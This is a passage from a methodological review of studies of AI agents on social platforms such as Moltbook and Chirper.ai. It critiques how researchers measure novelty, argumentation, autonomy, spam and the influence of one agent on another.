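The researchers infer that by the fifteenth comment, about two thirds of what each new comment contains has already been said. More precisely, about two thirds of its words appear in earlier comments. Much of the decline in new words would happen even if the comments had nothing to do with each other. A word that occurs in 5% of all comments has a 77% chance of appearing at least once in the first 29 (1 − 0.95²⁹ = 0.77). Researchers could get a baseline by building artificial threads from comments on thirty different posts. If the share of new words in these threads fell to 25% by the thirtieth comment, only the further drop to 10% in real threads would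 need an explanation specific to real threads.

The later rows also come from unusually busy posts. Only posts with at least thirty comments can contribute to the last row, and 95% of posts have 24 or fewer. Busy threads attract repetitive scripts, so part of the curve may reflect a change in which threads are averaged.

Low novelty doesn't necessarily mean that agents ignore each other, either. People who argue about one claim keep using the same words. A thread of unrelated advertisements could stay highly novel, so novelty is informative only alongside a measure of relevance.

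A comparison with people suggests that some of the redundancy is real. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, had AI agents continue discussions taken from Reddit and measured the average similarity between comments. It was 0.225 for human comments, 0.541 for agents without personas, and 0.458 for agents with personas modelled on real Reddit users. Discussions on Moltbook, where agents run on different models, were more varied than the simulated ones with personas but less varied than those on Reddit. The simulated agents could read earlier comments, so their similarity could come from copying as well as from a shared model. A control run where each agent saw only the original post would separate these two causes.

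### Do agents argue?

An argument-relation classifier labels the logical relation between two texts. Zerhoudi and colleagues applied one to Moltbook, mostly to pairs made up of a post and its first comment, or a first comment and the reply below it. The classifier found no argumentative relation in 64.6% of pairs, inference (one text supporting the other) in 34.2%, a rephrase in 1.3%, and conflict in only 0.01%. The researchers conclude that agents hardly ever argue.

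Ruiz-Dolz, Alemany and colleagues trained the classifier for *Transformer-Based Models for Automatic Identification of Argument Relations* (2020), using televised debates from the 2016 US presidential election and Reddit discussions of them. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.70 across the four relations on held-out pairs from the same material. On a BBC discussion programme, the average fell to 0.61. Moltbook differs from the training material more than that programme does, since its posts include code, advertisements and reflections on being an AI.

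Results on a related task give more reason for caution. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested four language models on 17 datasets for detecting whether a sentence contains an argument. The models did well on familiar datasets but markedly worse on new ones, because they had partly learned which topics went with arguments. One of the four was from the same model family as the classifier used on Moltbook.

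When Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues examined the classifier's mistakes, 70% of the misclassified inferences had been labelled "no relation", often because a pronoun made it unclear what the speaker was referring to. Forum replies are full of such pronouns, so the classifier may miss inferences on Moltbook too. About half of the misclassified conflicts had been labelled as inference, so the 34.2% on Moltbook may include some disagreement. The classifier was also trained on pairs of single statements. A post may contain dozens, and Zerhoudi and colleagues don't describe splitting posts up.

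The 64.6% nearly matches the share of unrelated pairs in the training data, which Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues set at 65% by adding random pairs. This may be a coincidence. The classifier didn't simply reproduce the training proportions, because it labelled almost none of the Moltbook pairs as conflicts, while conflicts made up 7% of the training pairs.

Running the classifier on two other sets of comments would make the result much easier to interpret. The first would be comments paired with randomly chosen posts. If the classifier found no relation in about 65% of these pairs too, the Moltbook figure would be no evidence of whether comments respond to their posts. If it found none in 95%, the 30-point difference would suggest that many do. The second set would come from ordinary Reddit threads, because Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their conflict rate with human disagreement only in general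 terms. The near-absence of conflict is suggestive, but the rate of one in 10,000 is too uncertain to use as an estimate.

### Disagreement, paraphrase and padding

Even a perfect argument classifier would not measure whether a reply uses the post it answers. The reply "Which version of the script are you running?" neither supports nor contradicts the post about backups, but it uses the post and may be the most helpful response. A reply of "I completely agree" takes a position without using anything specific from the post.

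Rejecting a message can require close attention to it, so a study that counts only supportive replies can miss some that use what they answer. One Moltbook poster boasted that a payment network could handle over 1,000 transactions per second. A commenter replied that speed is the easy part, and that the claim means little if it depends on a few well-equipped operators. Shekkizhar and Earle's judge model scored this reply 5 out of 5 for both responsiveness and new information.

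Paraphrase causes the opposite problem, because a paraphrase depends heavily on the message but adds nothing to it. Padding is even harder to detect. A script can insert a post's title into a fixed sentence, such as "Your point about backup scripts deleting logs is so important." This comment would score above the shuffled baseline on word overlap and embedding similarity, and a dependence model would easily match it to its post.

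One way to detect padding in a comment is to remove every phrase it shares with the post and check whether the rest still fits that post better than others. "Your point about … is so important" would fit any post on the site, but "Verify the checksum after the …" still fits a post about a failed upload better than one about a full disk, because the agent had to work out what would solve the problem.

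## How instructions, timers, human operators and spam shape the figures

A comment that would fit under any post may come from an agent that ignored the post, an agent whose checklist includes commenting often, a person posting through an agent's account, or a script with no language model. The measures described so far can give all four the same low score. A figure for a whole forum may therefore reflect the site's instructions or the agents' owners more than the agents' own tendencies.

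Instructions affect where agents post. About 63% of the posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected are in one community, "general", although the site had 5,400 communities. In Moltbook's archived instruction files, every example of how to post uses "general" as the destination. The crowding is therefore weak evidence that agents seek each other out.

Instructions can raise scores too. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on Moltbook with a checklist that begins with answering comments on the agent's own posts. Each agent went through the list about 400 times in a week. If such agents return to their threads more often than other agents do, the checklist is the obvious explanation.

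### Six changes to the instruction files

Zerhoudi and colleagues tried to measure these effects using copies of Moltbook's instruction files from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They found six relevant changes across 41 copies dated 30 January to 5 March 2026, and compared activity in the week before each change with activity in the week after. For the last change, they had only four days of later data. The final column of the table lists other possible explanations.

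| Date | Change | What followed | What else may have caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect | An outage and rapid growth may have hidden an effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% | A wave of token posts on 9 February |
| 8 February | New agents limited to 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in 24 hours | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% | The same wave |
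| 14 February | Rule against promoting cryptocurrency in "general" | Crypto posts there fell by 83% | Other posts there fell by about 79% |
| 25 February | Maths puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160% | Two changes at once |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with replies as first priority | Posts fell by 48% | The end of a surge |

The researchers conclude that hard constraints change behaviour at once, while soft guidance has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. Several of the before-and-after comparisons are too confounded to support this conclusion.

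The limits on new agents are the best example. Average first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96, but posts hardly changed, from 3.78 to 3.57. Comments must therefore have fallen from about 29 per new agent to about 0.4. A limit of 20 comments would stop very active agents at 20, but it doesn't explain an average near zero. The average number of posts also stayed above the limit of three, so some agents must have exceeded that limit on their first active day.

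A change in who was joining explains the pattern better. Ayan found that 73,750 agents made their first post on 9 February, the day after the limits appeared. Of the 371,221 posts that day, 356,484 were token operations, which are automated claims of cryptocurrency. That leaves 14,737 other posts, so at least 80% of the newcomers posted only token operations that day. Accounts set up for this purpose have little reason to comment or explore other communities. The limits may have had some effect, but the 88% figure also reflects the arrival of a different population.

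The rule against crypto promotion may account for only about 900 of the nearly 20,000 daily crypto posts that disappeared from "general". Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that all other posts fell from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day, or by 79%. If crypto posts had fallen at the same rate, about 5,100 a day would have remained, roughly 900 more than actually did.

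The March redesign added an instruction to agents not to post "just because it's been a while". Posts then fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day. But agents had made only 12,176 posts a day before the changes of 25 February, so activity in March was still 45% above its level two weeks earlier. The fall could therefore be the end of a surge rather than an effect of the instruction. The date of the instruction is also uncertain, because the archive first captured the new checklist on 5 March and the researchers estimate that it appeared around 1 March.

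The same redesign told agents to respond first to activity on their own posts, yet the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the change needed more time. That explanation fits poorly with their view that checklist steps work quickly, since an agent on a 30-minute timer would have visited 192 times in four days. Perhaps the busiest accounts were scripts that never read the checklist, or the crawl missed authors' replies. The redesign also added a checklist step asking agents to upvote posts and comments they enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

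The distinction between hard and soft constraints is also blurred. The paper counts the crypto rule and the March line about posting among the constraints that work, although both are sentences in a file, just like the advice to upvote. It also explains the absence of authors first by a missing checklist step and then by the underlying model, on the grounds that no instruction change affected that absence. Only the last change addressed replies, so the earlier ones don't test the second explanation.

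Researchers who run their own agents could settle such questions by giving a random half of the agents a checklist with the reply step and the other half one without it. If both groups ran in the same week, a surge in spam or a change in the feed would affect them alike.

### How many people are behind the accounts

Owners also shape the figures, because they write the files that set an agent's personality, interests and posting rules, and can post through its account themselves. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) documents two spam campaigns on 31 January, before Moltbook tested whether posters were agents. Two accounts with similar names, probably run by one operator, published 7,179 posts from a few templates, 4,999 of them within one minute.

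It is unclear how many people run Moltbook's agents. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 106,916 X accounts that owners had linked to agents. They found that all but eight were linked to exactly one agent and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms.

A person who wants a hundred agents can open a hundred X accounts, so separate accounts don't show that agents have separate operators. The linked accounts had a median of zero followers, and 98.8% still had the default picture, as one would expect of accounts opened only for registration. Zhang and colleagues found one token message posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names. A shared operator is a simpler explanation for this than contact between the agents.

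A single operator can also dominate the comments. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's early data, almost all of them on 5 February. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li infers that one person controlled them, although the comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents. Any average over comments that includes 5 February partly reflects these four accounts.

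### Reading autonomy from posting times

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting. The idea is that a timer should produce evenly spaced posts, while a person will prompt an agent at odd moments. Li measured the spacing with the coefficient of variation,

CV = s / m

where m is the average interval between an agent's posts and s is the standard deviation of those intervals. An agent that posts after 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.0 hours has a CV of about 0.02. If posts come completely at random, the CV is about 1, and bursts separated by long silences push it higher.

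Li used only posts, because comments are often reactions, and required at least five posts per agent. Of the 9,838 agents that qualified, Li classed the 15.3% with a CV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CV above 1.0 as human-influenced, while 29.9% fell in between. The agents that didn't qualify, 82% of all agents, had posted too rarely to classify.

Li then traced six topics that had attracted press attention, including claims of consciousness, a lobster-themed religion and hostility to humans. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concluded that people had driven most of these stories. But the timing test could classify only four of the six originators. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, a random sample of four would include no autonomous agents about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51). Li also cites a decline in all six topics after a site shutdown, by factors of 1.5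 to 7.2, but fading novelty could also explain this.

The test can misclassify an agent that follows its timer perfectly. Suppose an agent wakes at fixed intervals and, each time, posts with probability p. The interval between posts is then a random number of timer periods, with mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p, so

CV = √(1 − p)

If an agent decides at each waking whether to post, and does so half the time, the gaps between its posts have a CV of 0.71, which counts as ambiguous. To fall below 0.5 and count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its wakings, or over 36 times a day on a 30-minute timer. The agents Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, which is too many for one post per visit on a four-hour timer and too few to reach 36 on a 30-minute one. Many of them probably posted on a fixed schedule instead of deciding at each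 visit.

An outage can put an agent that posts regularly into the human-influenced class. An agent that posts every four hours, with four posts before a 44-hour shutdown and four after it, has a CV of at least 1.4. Li doesn't mention removing the shutdown from the intervals. In two shorter periods after the restart, 47.9% and 39.3% of agents counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% for the full fortnight. New agents and longer observation may explain part of the difference, but intervals that span the shutdown would also lower the full-fortnight figure.

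This possible error also weakens the test's main validation. After the shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this as a sign that human-operated agents returned first. But the agents that returned early had probably also posted before the shutdown, so the gap could have made their timing look irregular. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that timer-driven agents resumed before human operators did.

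The dates of the 44-hour shutdown are doubtful. Li gives start and end times that are 68 hours apart, and 10a Labs recorded bursts of posts more than three hours after the supposed start.

### Automated but irregular

The most active accounts act irregularly but are plainly automated. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of their data. They classed 99 as irregular (a CV of at least 0.7), but most of these agents acted faster than a person could sustain. About 26% of all intervals between their actions were shorter than a second.

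This doesn't directly contradict Li's results, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted both posts and comments, while Li excluded comments and intervals shorter than a second. Some of the 99 may have posted on a regular schedule and commented in bursts. The result does show that irregular activity alone isn't a sign that a person is operating the agent.

*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) accepts that strict regularity around the clock indicates automation but denies that irregularity indicates a human author. An agent may wake early because someone mentions it, or late because it has reached a usage limit, its owner has closed the laptop, or the model budget has run out. It may also check the site and decide not to post. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, the researchers sometimes had to restart their scheduled agents by hand, at shorter or longer intervals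 than planned. Those agents would be useful for checking Li's method because the researchers know when each one was running on schedule.

Lewis also looked for posts that a person could not have typed. An agent called void_watcher had published a design for an artificial language. Three other agents commented on it within a minute, and about three minutes later void_watcher posted three different replies within 1.1 seconds. In one, it conceded a flaw that a commenter had pointed out and outlined a fix. In another, it accepted a proposed addition to the grammar. Nobody could have written these replies before seeing the comments or typed all three in a second.

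The timing is less conclusive for the other agents. The prominent early agent eudaemon_0 posted two comments less than a millisecond apart, each more than 700 characters long. The owner could have prepared both texts and sent them together, as with other very short gaps. The void_watcher case is stronger because the replies depend on recent messages, which also makes it good evidence of uptake.

Lewis's evidence rules out a person typing the text by hand, but not a person prompting the agent or model to write it. The owner could have told the agent to answer its comments, or asked a model for three drafts and submitted them with a script. Lewis also selected the agents for close study, so we can't tell from them how common such behaviour is.

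An account can therefore be automated without being autonomous. A script that posts the same line every hour has posting intervals with a CV near zero and would count as autonomous in Li's classification, although it makes no decisions. One cluster of posts about minting a token called CLAW came mostly from agents classified as autonomous. For studying whether agents interact, knowing whether a reply depended on another agent's message is usually more useful than knowing whether a person prompted it.

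### Posts that nobody is meant to read

Most posts on Moltbook in its first two months were token operations addressed to no one. They used MBC-20, a protocol that outside developers adapted from a similar one for Bitcoin. To claim, or "mint", tokens, an agent publishes a short line of code that names the protocol, operation, token and amount. A program outside Moltbook scans the site for such lines and credits the account, whether or not any other agent reads the post.

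Ayan separated these posts from ordinary writing with a filter that detects MBC-20 code, commands for launching tokens, and wallet registrations. The two kinds of post come mostly from different accounts. About 64% of posting agents published only token operations, 33% published only ordinary posts, and fewer than 4% did both.

| Measure | All posts | Token operations | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
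| Number of posts | 2,194,643 | 1,378,864 | 815,779 |
| Share with at least one comment | 28.0% | 8.2% | 61.3% |
| Comments per post | 5.13 | 1.33 | 11.54 |
| Median length in characters | 107 | 78 | 630 |

Excluding token operations more than doubles the share of posts that get a comment. Token operations also help explain why that share collapsed after 5 February, when Moltbook told agents to visit more often. The week after the change includes 9 February, when 96% of posts were token operations. Agents may have kept answering ordinary posts much as before while token operations, which needed no answer, made up more of the total.

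Ayan also writes that removing the token posts makes the shallow threads and low reciprocity in earlier studies much less pronounced, but the paper's own figures don't support this. The average depth is 1.03 for all comments and reciprocity is 2.69% for the filtered posts, both at the low end of the published range.

Removing token posts could hardly change depth much, because 83.7% of comments were on ordinary posts. Even if all the nested comments, 6.6% of the total, were under ordinary posts, their share there would be only 6.6 / 83.7 = 7.9%. Reciprocity could change more, but probably still not by much. If 16.3% of the arrows in the reply network pointed to token posts and none were returned, removing them would raise reciprocity from about 2.25% to 2.69%.

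Token posts can't explain the shallow threads of Moltbook's first days either. Of the posts Holtz collected from those days, 94.6% had a comment. If only 8.2% of token posts drew a comment, as in Ayan's data, token posts could have made up at most about 6% of the posts Holtz collected.

Spam generally distorts averages over the kind of content it adds, whether posts or comments. Suppose agents comment on 60% of the 5,000 ordinary posts on a forum, and a script then adds 5,000 copies of a template post that get no comments. The share of posts with a comment drops to 30%, but average thread depth stays the same. If the script instead leaves 5,000 stock comments directly under the posts, average depth falls and the share of posts with a comment may rise.

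### A procedure for filtering and reporting

Labeling suspect material is better than deleting it, because no single filter suits every measure. The following steps would reveal most of the distortions described above.

1. Archive the site's instruction files along with its posts, and split the data at each change. Record outages too, and leave them out when calculating intervals.
2. Count only posts that other agents could see. After 25 February, 66.8% of new posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data were still awaiting verification. If those posts were hidden, a lack of comments under them is no evidence that agents ignored them.
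3. Identify token operations by their format, not by keywords. Zhang and colleagues found crypto-related words in 55.5% of posts, partly because "MOLT" is both a token and part of the site's name. Moltbook's own spam flag isn't enough either, because it marks only 10% of posts.
4. For measures of conversation, remove the token posts but keep their authors' other posts. Among agents that published both kinds for at least a week, 59% moved towards ordinary writing over time, so a filter on accounts would discard real comments.
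5. Group copied templates, near-identical names and synchronised bursts under a probable operator, and repeat the analysis with each group counted as one participant. Keep other agents' replies to templates, because an agent can respond to spam.
6. Keep agents with irregular timing. If timing matters to the question, report results separately for regular and irregular agents.

Researchers should not filter comments by the property they are studying. If they delete every comment that shares no words with its post and then measure word overlap, the remaining comments will look responsive whatever the agents did. Repetition is a safer criterion for filtering out copied comments, but removing repeated comments will still raise measures of variety.

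Removed posts also have to be subtracted from both the numerator and the denominator of a percentage. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that without crypto spam, the share of posts in "general" would drop from 63% to about 23%. That calculation removes the spam from "general" but leaves it in the total for the site. Removing it from both gives 38%.

Researchers should publish their results with and without the spam filter, and state the filter's exact rules. Unfiltered results show what an agent may encounter on the site, including scams and malicious instructions, while filtered results are better for judging whether agents that write for each other also respond to each other. The rules are needed because definitions of spam can vary even within one paper. Zerhoudi and colleagues put token spam at 64.1% of all posts in "general", but their before-and-after figures for crypto posts there are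 all 55.2% or lower, so the two counts probably use different definitions.

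## Whether contact changes what agents do later

An agent can answer a message in detail and then behave as if it had never read it, which would be uptake without influence. Two tests on Moltbook found almost no lasting change after contact, while two studies of Chirper.ai found that agents came to resemble the accounts they followed. Neither set of results clearly shows whether contact changes agents, since agents can grow alike without affecting each other. The best evidence comes from an experiment with identical agents, in which writing alone produced about three quarters as much change as conversation.

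### Growing alike without contact

Suppose one agent follows another, and three months later the two write more alike than before. The follower may have picked up habits from the other agent. But it may have chosen to follow an agent that already resembled it, a tendency called homophily. A common cause, such as an update to the model both run on, could have changed both. Or each may have drifted independently, for instance because its memory file filled with its own posts, and the two happened to drift the same way.

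*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives three reasons why two friends, Ian and Joey, might both jump off a bridge. Joey's example might inspire Ian, they might be friends because they both love thrills, or the bridge might be falling down. Holding Joey back would help to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's jump affects Ian. Similarly, shutting down the first AI agent with a bad habit protects the others if the habit passes from agent to agent, but not if it comes from a model they share.

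Homophily may explain why two agents grow alike, even if they do so only after they meet. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries then change both students' weight, so the change follows the friendship even though neither student caused it in the other. Similarly, two agents might meet in a community about a new tool because their owners had both just installed it, and both would then write about the tool for weeks.

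### What records of ties and posts cannot settle

Shalizi and Thomas showed that more data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Let X be an agent's hidden traits, Y what it does, and A the fact that agent i follows agent j. If hidden traits affect both whom agents follow and what they do, the following chain exists even when nobody influences anybody:

Yⱼ yesterday ← Xⱼ → A ← Xᵢ → Yᵢ today

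Agent j's behaviour yesterday is evidence of j's traits. Because agent i chose to follow j, j's traits are also evidence of i's traits, which affect what i does today. So j's behaviour yesterday predicts i's behaviour today.

When agents follow others like themselves, their posts can be strongly correlated even without any contact. Suppose half the agents in a population post about cryptocurrency on 70% of days and the other half on 10% of days. Agents follow only others in their own half, and none of them reads any posts. If the followed agent posted about cryptocurrency yesterday, its follower does so today with probability 62.5%. If it didn't, the probability is 25%. Controlling for the follower's own past behavior barely narrows this gap. Among followers that did not post about cryptocurrency yesterday, the probabilities are 52% and 16%.

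No statistical method can recover the size of the influence from such records without strong further assumptions, and assuming that all relationships are linear isn't enough. Researchers would have to record every trait that affects behaviour, or every trait that affects the choice of ties. This is rarely possible for people, because such rich data are very expensive to collect. It should be easier for AI agents, since researchers could record an agent's model version, instructions and memory files, which contain much of what makes it differ from other agents. But on Moltbook the owners hold those files, and public crawls don't include them.

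An experimenter can avoid the problem by deciding at random who meets whom. Shalizi and Thomas also mention an approach by Elwert and Christakis that needs no experiment. It compares j with a third party that is as similar to i as j is but cannot have influenced i. If j's behaviour predicts i's better than the third party's does, the difference is presumably due to influence.

Another proposed way to detect influence uses one-way ties, which make up most of the ties on Moltbook, but it can suggest influence where there is none. It assumes that if i follows j but j doesn't follow i, influence should run mainly from j to i, whereas a shared environment should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with homophily and no influence, and j's past still predicted i's behaviour differently from the way i's past predicted j's. This can happen when agents that attract followers differ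 systematically from their followers, as prominent accounts on a forum probably do.

The opposite error is also possible. When behaviour does spread through a network of similar agents, a trait that has no effect on the behaviour can still predict it strongly. A habit that spread between agents might therefore look like a product of the model they share.

### Moltbook before and after a comment

Li and colleagues tested for influence in Moltbook data up to 8 February 2026. For each comment, they took the 20 posts that the commenter had written just before it and the 20 it wrote just after. They then used embeddings to measure how similar these posts were to the post that drew the comment:

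change = average similarity of later posts − average similarity of earlier posts

The subtraction removes stable homophily. An agent that always writes about databases and comments on a post about databases will score high both before and after, so its change is zero. To allow for topics that rise and fall across the site, the researchers repeated the calculation with random posts that the agent had not commented on, chosen from the same day. If similarity rises from 0.30 to 0.33 for the post with the comment and from 0.10 to 0.12 for the random post, only 0.01 of the rise can be attributed to contact.

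The changes centred on zero and largely overlapped with the baseline. Comparing short sequences of words instead of embeddings gave the same result. This is the evidence for what the researchers call "interaction without influence".

However, overlapping distributions can hide a real average effect. Suppose the change varies between comments with a standard deviation of 0.05 and contact adds 0.005 on average. The two distributions then overlap by 96%, although an average over 10,000 independent comments would easily reveal the effect. Averaging over windows of 20 posts also dilutes brief changes. If one later post uses the idea and its similarity to the target rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the window's average rises by only 0.03.

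Many of the comments aren't independent either. Ten accounts wrote about 42% of the 1.8 million comments, and one of them wrote 166,624. If such an account also posts, hundreds of its comments may fall between the same two posts and be compared with the same 40 posts. The test also leaves out most agents if it requires a full window of posts on each side of a comment, because the average author had written between seven and eight posts.

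Temporary interests could also hide influence. An agent that is briefly interested in a topic will write about it, comment on a post about it and then move on. Its later posts would be less similar to the post it commented on than its earlier ones were, which could cancel out a small positive effect of contact. Comparing against a random post from the same day doesn't correct for this, because that post usually has nothing to do with the agent's interest. A post on the same topic that the agent never opened would be a better comparison, but finding one requires a record of what agents read.

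Embeddings would also barely register some changes that matter for safety, such as an agent adopting a single command, link or way around a rule from another agent's post. If the agent then used it outside Moltbook, they would miss the change completely.

### Learning from votes

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents move towards the kind of post that other agents reward. They divided each agent's posts into successive blocks of ten and picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, a score being upvotes minus downvotes. They then checked whether the next block moved towards the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones:

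net progress = increase in distance from worst-scored posts − increase in distance from best-scored posts

If the distance from the best posts falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and the distance from the worst rises from 0.40 to 0.42, net progress is 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the scores among the ten posts in each block. This baseline is strong because it keeps the texts and their order and removes only the link between a post and its score. The observed values again centred on zero and nearly matched the shuffled ones.

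The test shows that agents didn't follow votes, but many of them may have had few votes to follow. More than a third of the posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined had no upvotes, so the three "best" posts in a block may differ from the rest by a single vote or by none. Some votes also arrive too late, since an agent that writes its next ten posts within the hour can't respond to votes that come in overnight.

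Li and colleagues also measured drift in agents with at least ten posts by comparing the average embedding of the first half of each agent's posts with that of the second half. The agents drifted in different directions and, on average, moved neither towards nor away from the centre of the site's discussion. More active agents drifted less, which the researchers call inertia, though they grant that small samples may make less active agents look changeable. This sampling effect could produce most of the pattern. For an agent that never changes and whose posts have an average pairwise similarity of 0.3, the expected distance between the two halves is about 0.32 with ten posts and 0.04 with a hundred.

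All these tests depend on agents storing something between sessions, which some Moltbook agents may not do. The memory swaps by Alisch and colleagues suggest that stored text can carry influence in agents that have it. Li and colleagues looked for signs of shared memory by publishing 45 posts that asked Moltbook's agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because the agents that remembered something may never have seen the posts. Running the before-and-after test separately for agents with and without lasting memory would be more informative.

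### Neighbours that grow alike on Chirper.ai

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* reaches the opposite conclusion about Chirper.ai, using 7 million posts by 32,000 agents over about a year. Its evidence of homophily is fairly direct, since agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents that were similar to them when the tie formed. To test for influence, the study compared the similarity of connected agents by how long they had been connected, and found that it rose about sixfold in a year. Similarity also rose among 4,805 agents created without a backstory, the text in which an owner describes an agent's character, so matching backstories can't be the whole explanation.

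The crucial comparison would be with pairs of agents that were never connected. If a change of model made the whole population write more alike, similarity would rise for those pairs too. The study gives a reason to suspect such a trend, because a detector of AI-written text recognised the agents' posts more easily over time. The study suggests that contact with other agents reinforced this style, but new models could have the same effect.

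The sixfold rise could also come partly from which ties last and how the similarity was calculated. Agents on Chirper.ai can unfollow each other, so ties that last a year may be those between agents that were always compatible. If each agent's average also includes more posts as the months pass, random differences between posts increasingly cancel out, and two agents with a little in common look more alike. For example, if each agent's posts have an average similarity of 0.2 to one another, averaging 50 posts per agent instead of one multiplies the measured similarity between two unchanging agents by 4.6. The sixfold rise is best read as descriptive, not causal, which is how the authors describe their work.

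*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* separates the explanations more carefully. A language model gave each agent's posts a weekly score from 0 for stereotypically masculine language to 100 for stereotypically feminine language. After filtering, the data covered about 20,000 English-language agents over 52 weeks. The researchers then modelled how each agent's score changed from one week to the next:

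change = φ × own score last week + γ × average score of followed agents last week + agent constant + week constant + error

The agent constant absorbs everything about an agent that stays the same, including stable homophily. The week constant absorbs shocks that hit all agents equally. A positive γ then means that agents moved towards the accounts they followed. The researchers also estimated γ with instrumental variables, which use only variation in the followed agents' scores that should be unrelated to the follower's own circumstances.

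In both versions, γ was positive and statistically significant in weeks 33–48, roughly from mid-December 2023 to the end of March 2024, but near zero or not significant in earlier weeks. Homophily was present in the first eight weeks, when a difference of one standard deviation in score reduced the odds of a new tie by 17.5%. In weeks 17–32, however, agents slightly favoured accounts that differed from them.

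This is better evidence of influence than the sixfold rise, though a common cause that neither constant accounts for could still explain it. Chirper.ai ran its agents on a pool of model variants. If agents on the same variant tended to follow each other, an update to that variant would shift a whole neighbourhood without shifting the site as a whole. The researchers name a change of models around July 2023 as a limitation, but that was months before the period in which they found influence. It is unclear which models were running by then, because the researchers say mainly Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in 2025, after the data end.

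If the influence on Chirper.ai is real, memory may explain why Moltbook looks different. Chirper.ai gives each agent a short text summary of its past encounters, while an agent's memory on Moltbook depends on how its owner set it up. Both studies of Chirper.ai describe this memory, although Li and colleagues list the site as lacking agent-level memory.

### Identical agents and 30 rounds of talk

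An experimenter can rule out homophily by starting with identical agents and assigning their partners. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, November 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, called SocCogEval. Each run had eight agents with the same model (Qwen3-122B), instructions and settings. The agents had to divide a budget, which was a $10 million community grant in the Greenfield scenario and $5 million to help a company adopt AI in the Riverton scenario.

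In the main condition, the eight agents formed two groups of four, and the private briefs given to each group stressed different priorities. In Riverton, for example, one brief emphasised efficiency and technology, and the other emphasised training and support for employees. The agents then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, always within their own group.

The outcome had nothing to do with budgets. Before and after the 30 rounds, each agent filled in the BFI-10, a personality questionnaire with ten items rated from 1 to 5, which gives scores for five traits. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in those scores:

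drift = Σ |score after − score before|, over the five traits

It can range from 0 to 20. The researchers averaged it over the eight agents to get one number per run. The table gives the average over runs, with the two bottom rows calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift, Greenfield | Drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private brief, then conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
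| Private brief, then writing alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Private brief only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| No brief, conversation | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| No brief, no conversation | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Agents that talked drifted more than agents that only had the brief, by 0.917 in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton. This is about 0.18 points per trait on the five-point scale, a small but consistent change. In Greenfield, every run with conversation drifted more than every run without it. Of the 1,287 ways to label five of the 13 runs "brief only", only the actual one gives so large a difference, so p = 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In Riverton, p was 0.0039.

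The agents that did nothing between questionnaires still drifted, because the model's answers are partly random. Zheng and colleagues removed that randomness by asking the saved agents again at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely answer. The agents with only a brief then gave the same answers both times, while those that had talked still drifted by 1.227 and 1.094. So randomness in the answers doesn't explain the difference between these two conditions.

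Interpreting this result depends on the agents that wrote alone. They had the same briefs and kind of memory as the agents in conversation, and generated text as often as those agents were meant to. Three times a round, they reasoned privately about the budget, with instructions not to address, quote or simulate anyone else. They drifted more than agents with the brief alone, by 0.688 in Greenfield (p = 0.016) and 0.713 in Riverton (p = 0.008). Writing without a partner therefore produced 75% of the extra drift in Greenfield and 78% in Riverton.

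The remaining gaps between conversation and writing alone, 0.230 in Greenfield and 0.200 in Riverton, were not statistically significant (p = 0.143 and 0.392). With so few runs, the experiment can't exclude a real effect of partners. The 95% interval is −0.03 to 0.48 in Greenfield and −0.10 to 0.51 in Riverton. If the observed gaps and the variation between runs are typical, detecting the effect with 80% probability would take about 17 runs per condition in Greenfield and over 50 in Riverton.

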